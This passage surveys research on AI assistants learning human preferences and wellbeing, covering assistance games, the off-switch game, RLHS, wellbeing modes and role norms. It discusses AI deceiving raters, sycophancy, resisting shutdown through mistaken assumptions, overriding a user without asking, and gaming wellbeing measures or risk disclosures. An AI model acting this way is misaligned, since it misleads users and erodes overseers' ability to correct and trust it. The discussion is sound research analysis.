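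Reward functions are only one kind of evidence about what a person wants. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats demonstrations, comparisons, pushing a robot away and switching it off as choices that reveal something about the person's preferences. A machine that learns from all of these has to decide when to act and when to find out more.

An assistance game is a mathematical model of this situation. *AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a game in which a person and an assistant act in the same world and share a reward function that only the person knows at first. The assistant does well only if the person gets what they want, so it can't earn reward by fooling them, whereas a model in RLHF can earn reward by fooling a rater.

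Suppose the piano player's assistant is thinking of cancelling his television subscription. It estimates an 80% chance that this would benefit him by 10 points and a 20% chance that it would harm him by 20. Cancelling without asking would benefit him by 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 20 = 4 points on average. If the assistant asks first, and he says no whenever cancelling would be bad for him, the average is 8. Asking adds 4 points, so the assistant should ask unless the interruption would bother him more than that. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) applies similar reasoning to a robot that could prevent people from turning it off. If the robot takes into account that its estimate of what they want may be wrong, it can have a reason to let them turn it off.

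The result depends on how far the machine trusts the person's judgement. If the assistant thinks the piano player is right about such things with probability q, asking is worth 8q − 4(1 − q), which beats going ahead only if q is above two thirds. An assistant that has concluded he is very short-sighted about television will cancel the subscription without asking. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (2017) makes the related point that in assistance games, originally called cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a mistake in the machine's assumptions about what people might value can remove its reason to obey an instruction to shut down.

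For years researchers could solve assistance games only in toy worlds with around ten possible goals. Laidlaw and colleagues built a Minecraft-style game in which a player builds a house from a plan the assistant can't see, one of more than 10^400 possible plans. Their assistant predicts both the plan and the player's next move, then searches through possible actions much as AlphaZero does in chess. Real players rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. The assistant also learned from corrections. When a player broke one block of a wall that was too tall, it removed other blocks at the same height.

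Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues (2026), in *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning*, applied the idea to language models. Their assistant lists several things a user might mean, predicts how the user would answer a question, and asks only if the answer is likely to improve its next action enough to outweigh the burden of asking. In tests on simulated household tasks, with language models playing the users, it satisfied 56% to 59% of users' preferences, compared with 44% for a model fine-tuned to ask clarifying questions, and it asked about a fifth as many questions. When users could easily correct a mistake afterwards, it often acted without asking.

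All of this still requires an accurate model of how people produce the evidence. Laidlaw and colleagues tried eight models of how people play a house-building game. The two that assumed near-perfect choices predicted real players poorly, and the best assistants came from models that combined planning with imitation of recorded games. The researchers could test these models because they knew which house each player was trying to build, but nobody has a comparable record of a person's values to check a model against.

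Uncertainty helps only if it covers the right possibilities. *The Specification Trap* (2025) points out that a machine in an assistance game is uncertain which utility function a person has, but assumes that the person has one. A machine with the wrong assumptions will also become more confident as evidence comes in, and then it will ask less. Uncertainty about the target protects well against extreme overoptimisation, at least while it lasts, but it doesn't solve the identifiability problem.

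### Asking again after the consequences

Another approach keeps people's ratings but collects them when people know more. In *RLHS*, Liang, Hu and colleagues (2025) trained chatbots to advise shoppers, who had to ask the chatbot about each product's features. In ordinary RLHF, a rater judges the conversation as soon as it ends. Their method, reinforcement learning from hindsight simulation, first uses a language model to simulate what the shopper does next and how it turns out. The rater sees this outcome before giving a rating, and might learn, for example, that the television the shopper bought doesn't have the 8K resolution she needed.

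A rater who has to judge at once must guess how the purchase will turn out, and a chatbot can improve that guess by exaggerating. It can't do this to the simulator, provided that the simulator never sees the conversation. The simulator may still be wrong about the world, but the chatbot gains nothing by making the shopper too optimistic. (It could still learn to recommend whatever the simulator happens to overrate.)

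The researchers used language models as raters during training, then tested two of the resulting chatbots on 200 people. They told each participant which feature the product had to have. A participant's "true utility" was −1 for buying a product without that feature, zero for buying nothing, and up to 1 for buying a suitable product at the lowest price.

| Result | Chatbot trained on immediate ratings | Chatbot trained on hindsight ratings |
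|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning how the purchase turned out (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| True utility | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate, based on wanting to return the product | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the first row would have seen no reason to prefer the better chatbot. Immediate ratings did correlate with true utility for the chatbot trained with hindsight, but there was no significant relationship for the other chatbot. This fits Goodhart's law, since shoppers' first impressions were informative about true utility until a chatbot had learned to produce good ones.

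The test was easy for hindsight because whether a television has 8K resolution is a matter of fact, and the participants found out within minutes. The man who walked out of his brother's wedding dinner may need years to find out whether he was right, and a language model's simulation of those years would be a guess.

Real outcomes arrive late and are hard to trace to their causes. If a woman talks to a chatbot for a year and then regrets leaving her job, one answer may have persuaded her to leave, 50 answers may each have influenced her a little, or her sister may have persuaded her. Researchers call the difficulty of tracing an outcome to its causes the credit-assignment problem.

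Anderson, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, discuss someone who keeps asking a chatbot about mixed signals from a person they like. "They're probably just busy" is a reasonable answer once, but repeating it for weeks can keep the user from facing the facts, and rating each reply separately won't reveal that. The researchers describe three ways to get a longer-term signal. The one that takes the fewest resources is to score each reply for things that psychologists link to wellbeing, such as helping the user live with uncertainty instead of settling the question too soon. A developer could also train a model to predict from part of a conversation how things will eventually turn out, and use its predictions as rewards. The method that takes the most resources is to follow up with people and compare whole series of conversations by how they ended.

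Only the last of these uses real outcomes, and it needs a great deal of data to separate the chatbot's influence from everything else in a person's life. The other two are easier to use, but they score each reply instead, and a model can learn to raise that score without improving anyone's life. Anderson and colleagues accept that the scores for single replies would need to be checked against outcomes that matter.

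Hindsight also corrects only the mistakes people discover. Once Bob is a conspiracy theorist, he will be grateful for his conversion, and the deceived wife could answer a survey every year without reporting any regret.

Kazeev and Phan (2026) argue that a system rewarded for good outcomes would learn to lie to people for their own good. A patient who has too much faith in a treatment may be more likely to keep taking it, and a runner who overestimates her chances may train harder. If a lie and an honest answer lead to equally good results, a score based on results will be the same for both. Honesty and good outcomes went together in the shopping experiment, so it gives no evidence about cases where they conflict. Kazeev and Phan want honesty to be a fixed limit on what the system may do, which even a very good result could not outweigh. That seems right for any theory on which being deceived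 is bad in itself. A hedonist would need another reason, such as the damage to trust when people find out.

### A mode designed for wellbeing

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to go further and offer at least one widely available, opt-in mode that they train and test for users' long-term wellbeing. The companies could keep ordinary training for coding or summarising, where people can judge the answer straight away. In the new mode, success would mean that days or weeks later people saw their situation more clearly, had made progress towards their goals, and did not regret what they had done.

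Users would also choose a role for the assistant. Suppose the retired bus driver who wants to invest her savings in her nephew's restaurant has told her assistant that she needs to keep enough for a new roof.

| Role | What the assistant might do |
|---|---|
| Concierge | Arranges the investment |
| Collaborator | Goes through the restaurant's accounts with her and works out what she would live on if it failed |
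| Coach | Points out that the investment would use up the money for the roof, and asks whether she feels able to say no to her nephew |

An assistant that disagreed with her would briefly explain why, citing her own goals or the evidence, and she could overrule it or change its role. It would also look for patterns over time, such as repeated requests for reassurance or signs that she was losing sleep. If it found one, it might slow the conversation down, mention the pattern and ask whether she wanted a different kind of help. The proposal also includes limits on harm to others, so the assistant would give at least some weight to the interests of the brother from the wedding dinner.

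Nobody has yet trained a leading model in quite this way, but some evidence suggests that a product built for wellbeing can help people. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (Cachia, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of an app called Flourish on 486 students at three American colleges in the autumn of 2024. Its chatbot, Sunnie, talks briefly with users about how they feel and then suggests an activity, such as writing in a journal, going for a walk or complimenting someone. The designers wanted it to send people back to their friends instead of keeping them talking to an AI.

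The researchers randomly assigned students either to a waiting list or to get the app, which they were asked to use at least two days a week. After six weeks the students with the app reported more positive feelings, by about a third of a standard deviation. Their loneliness fell faster, and their sense of belonging and resilience improved relative to the other group. Mindfulness and flourishing (a broad measure that includes meaning and relationships) declined in the waiting-list group but held steady among students with the app. The app had no detectable effect on negative feelings, depression, anxiety or stress.

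These results are encouraging but fragile. Six of the eight main measures narrowly reached statistical significance, but none would remain significant after a strict correction for testing eight measures at once. The students rated themselves, knew whether they had the app, and may have felt better partly because they expected to. Only 66% completed all four surveys. Two of the researchers work for the company that makes Flourish and sit on its board, and a third advises it and owns shares.

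This trial also compared people using an app with people on a waiting list who got nothing, whereas the trials that found no lasting benefit from warmer chatbots or personal advice compared one conversation with an AI to another. A paper diary and a weekly reminder to call a friend might have helped as much as the app.

Flourish also tests only part of the proposal. It ran on ordinary OpenAI models that psychologists had steered with written instructions, rather than on models trained on students' later wellbeing. Someone could therefore cite the trial as evidence that good product design is enough and that companies don't need to change how they train models. Anderson and colleagues reply that instructions will keep conflicting with a model's learned tendency to seek approval. The sycophantic GPT-4o update gives that reply some support, since OpenAI first changed the model's instructions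 and then withdrew the update.

### Who chooses the measure

The obvious worry about a machine that aims at people's wellbeing is that it will be paternalistic and override their wishes for their own good. Anderson and colleagues rely on consent to avoid this. Users choose the mode, can see why the assistant disagrees, and can always overrule it. This is a good answer to the worry that the assistant would bully people, because someone who hires a personal trainer doesn't lose their freedom when the trainer tells them to do ten more press-ups.

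It is a weaker answer to the question of who decides what counts as doing well. A user can turn the coach on or off, but the company chooses the outcome it is trained on, and the user may have no idea what that outcome is. A 40-year-old accountant might wonder whether to give up her job to paint. A coach trained to reduce regret might or might not warn her off, depending on whether people regret failed attempts more than chances they never took. A coach trained on progress towards goals might help her sell her first picture. One trained on life satisfaction would favour whatever people like her had been content with.

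An assistant could also game each of these measures. It can reduce regret by consoling people after bad decisions instead of preventing those decisions, and it can increase progress by steering people towards easy goals. This is the problem of adaptive preferences again, except that here the machine causes people to adapt. Several measures together would be harder to game than one, but someone would then have to decide how much each should count.

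Anderson and colleagues concede that opting in doesn't remove all paternalism, because the default setting and even the name of a mode influence what people choose. They want companies to publish what each mode aims at and to let outsiders check it. They also admit that following up with people is difficult and intrudes on their privacy. The people who most need a coach may also be the least likely to ask for one. For example, someone who comes to a chatbot every night for reassurance has already shown that they prefer a comforter to a coach.

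### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said

Both companies have publicly rejected engagement as a goal. In *What we're optimizing ChatGPT for*, a post from August 2025, OpenAI wrote that it cares less about time spent or clicks than about whether people leave having done what they came to do. It said it also looks at whether they return daily, weekly or monthly, as a sign that ChatGPT is useful. But return visits measure how much people want to use ChatGPT, and in the month-long trial of warmer and colder models, growing attachment to the AI was not a sign of better health.

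Anthropic trains its models on a written account of how they should think and behave, which it calls a constitution. In the version published in January 2026, Anthropic asks Claude to give weight to users' long-term flourishing as well as their immediate interests. Claude should be engaging only in the way that a trusted person who cares about us is engaging, and should encourage reliance only where the user would approve of it on reflection. This is close to the informed preferences on Gabriel's list, with some concern for wellbeing added.

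The companies have published more about harm than about benefit. In October 2025 OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users had conversations with explicit signs of suicidal planning, and that a similar share showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. ChatGPT had about 800 million weekly users at the time, so each figure represented more than a million people. In December 2025 Anthropic described how it tests Claude's replies to people who mention suicide or self-harm, and how it measures sycophancy. Such tests matter to the people concerned, but they measure what happens in a conversation, so a model could pass all of them without leaving anyone better off.

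### Norms for a role

Anthropic's comparison with a trusted person describes a role more than a quantity to increase. In *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024) argue that roles are the right target. They think preferences are a poor foundation because people construct them from reasons and values, often on the spot, and because preferences change and conflict across situations. Some values may also have no common scale. A woman choosing between her career and caring for her father may not have a ranking of the two for a machine to discover.

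"Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment" proposes that an AI system should meet the standards appropriate to its social role, and that everyone it affects should take part in agreeing on those standards. A system with a narrow job would follow the norms of that job. A general assistant would aim to be a good assistant, which is different from giving users whatever they prefer.

A good financial adviser handling the bus driver's investment would explain that restaurants often fail, check what she can afford to lose, disclose any commission, and then follow her instructions. The adviser can do this without a theory of wellbeing and without knowing whether the investment would make her life go better. An assistant that followed the same norms would not have to answer most of the questions about her motives that made her preference doubtful evidence of what is good for her. It would also have a reason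 not to spend weeks telling her how exciting the restaurant sounded, even if she enjoyed hearing it.

Role norms are modest by design. A system that followed them would let a user who understood the risks make a terrible investment, and many people would want it to. But role norms work best where a profession has long debated its standards, and no such tradition exists for a system that acts as tutor, therapist, secretary and friend to the same person.

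### Thick models of value

Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *Full-Stack Alignment*, agree that preferences leave out too much, but they doubt that written principles are enough. Suppose a student asks a chatbot instructed to be helpful for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers would help the student pass, refusing might help the student learn, and explaining the ideas would help somewhat with both. The word "helpful" doesn't determine which to choose, and the chatbot may choose differently each time.

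One proposal is to give machines "thick" models of value, which record what a person cares about, why they care about it, and how it connects to their other values. Its proponents compare these models to a grammar, which limits what counts as a sentence without dictating what anyone says. Such a model would have rules for separating values from cravings, passing fashions and slogans. One rule might be that a value must be part of living well and not just a means to something else. Friendship would pass this test, but getting rich would not. A machine that could apply the rule reliably would not have mistaken the shopkeeper's blanket for the purpose of her nap.

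In one of their examples, a user says she is interested in healthy living. An assistant that treated this as a simple target might try to improve her blood test results. An assistant with a thicker model would ask what matters to her about being healthy, and might learn that she wants energy and enjoys moving around. It could then suggest a dance class, even if the class would do little for her cholesterol.

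In the most developed method, people discuss with a language model what would matter in a good answer to a hard case. In one case, a Christian girl who is considering an abortion asks ChatGPT for advice. Some people who started by saying that ChatGPT should tell her not to do it, because of what the Bible says, ended up wanting her to have the chance to talk to mentors with more experience of life. Participants then judge whether someone would become wiser by moving from one such value to another, and the researchers combine the judgements into a map called a moral graph. In a representative sample of Americans, 89% agreed that the process and its result were fair, even if their own value did not win.

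That figure is impressive for a question about abortion, but it is a satisfaction rating given soon after a conversation with a chatbot, and it doesn't show that anyone's advice improved. Edelman and colleagues describe thick models as "still mostly theoretical", with few working examples.

The "full stack" in their title includes the companies and markets around an AI system. A user's wish for meaningful connection becomes an engagement score in the product, then a count of daily users for the company, and finally revenue. They suggest that an intermediary could bargain on behalf of thousands of users and pay an AI company according to how much their lives improved. This would change the company's incentives, but it would also tie a great deal of money to a measure of wellbeing, which is the situation Goodhart warned about.

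### Learning the norms

A machine still has to learn norms and values from what people say and do. People often break the norms they believe in, so an observer needs assumptions to tell which actions reflect those norms, just as it does to tell the piano player's values from his bad habits. Interviews help, but the interviewer can influence the answers. If a language model suggests a deeper reason and the user agrees, the user may have discovered something or may only be going along with it. Edelman and colleagues say it is an open question how to tell moral help from subtle manipulation.

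Kazeev and Phan object that agreed norms can still be bad, because a fair negotiation among people with bad values can end by approving those values. Where everyone expects to pay bribes, an assistant that follows locally agreed norms might help users arrange them. The researchers would therefore make some requirements non-negotiable. A system should solve the user's problem competently, but only within the limits of factual accuracy, honesty and the rule of law. Communities could decide most other things for themselves. Someone must still choose and interpret these limits, and the researchers discuss governments that require AI models to endorse official claims. But an outsider can check a model's factual claims without sharing its users' views on how to live.

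Norms can also be gamed. An adviser can technically disclose a risk by mentioning it in the middle of a long, cheerful paragraph, and a model that earns reward whenever a reviewer ticks "risk disclosed" may learn to do the same. A reviewer who suspects this can ask the bus driver what would happen to her money if the restaurant closed. Her answer is much easier to check than whether the investment would be good for her, though a correct answer would show only that she had understood the risk.
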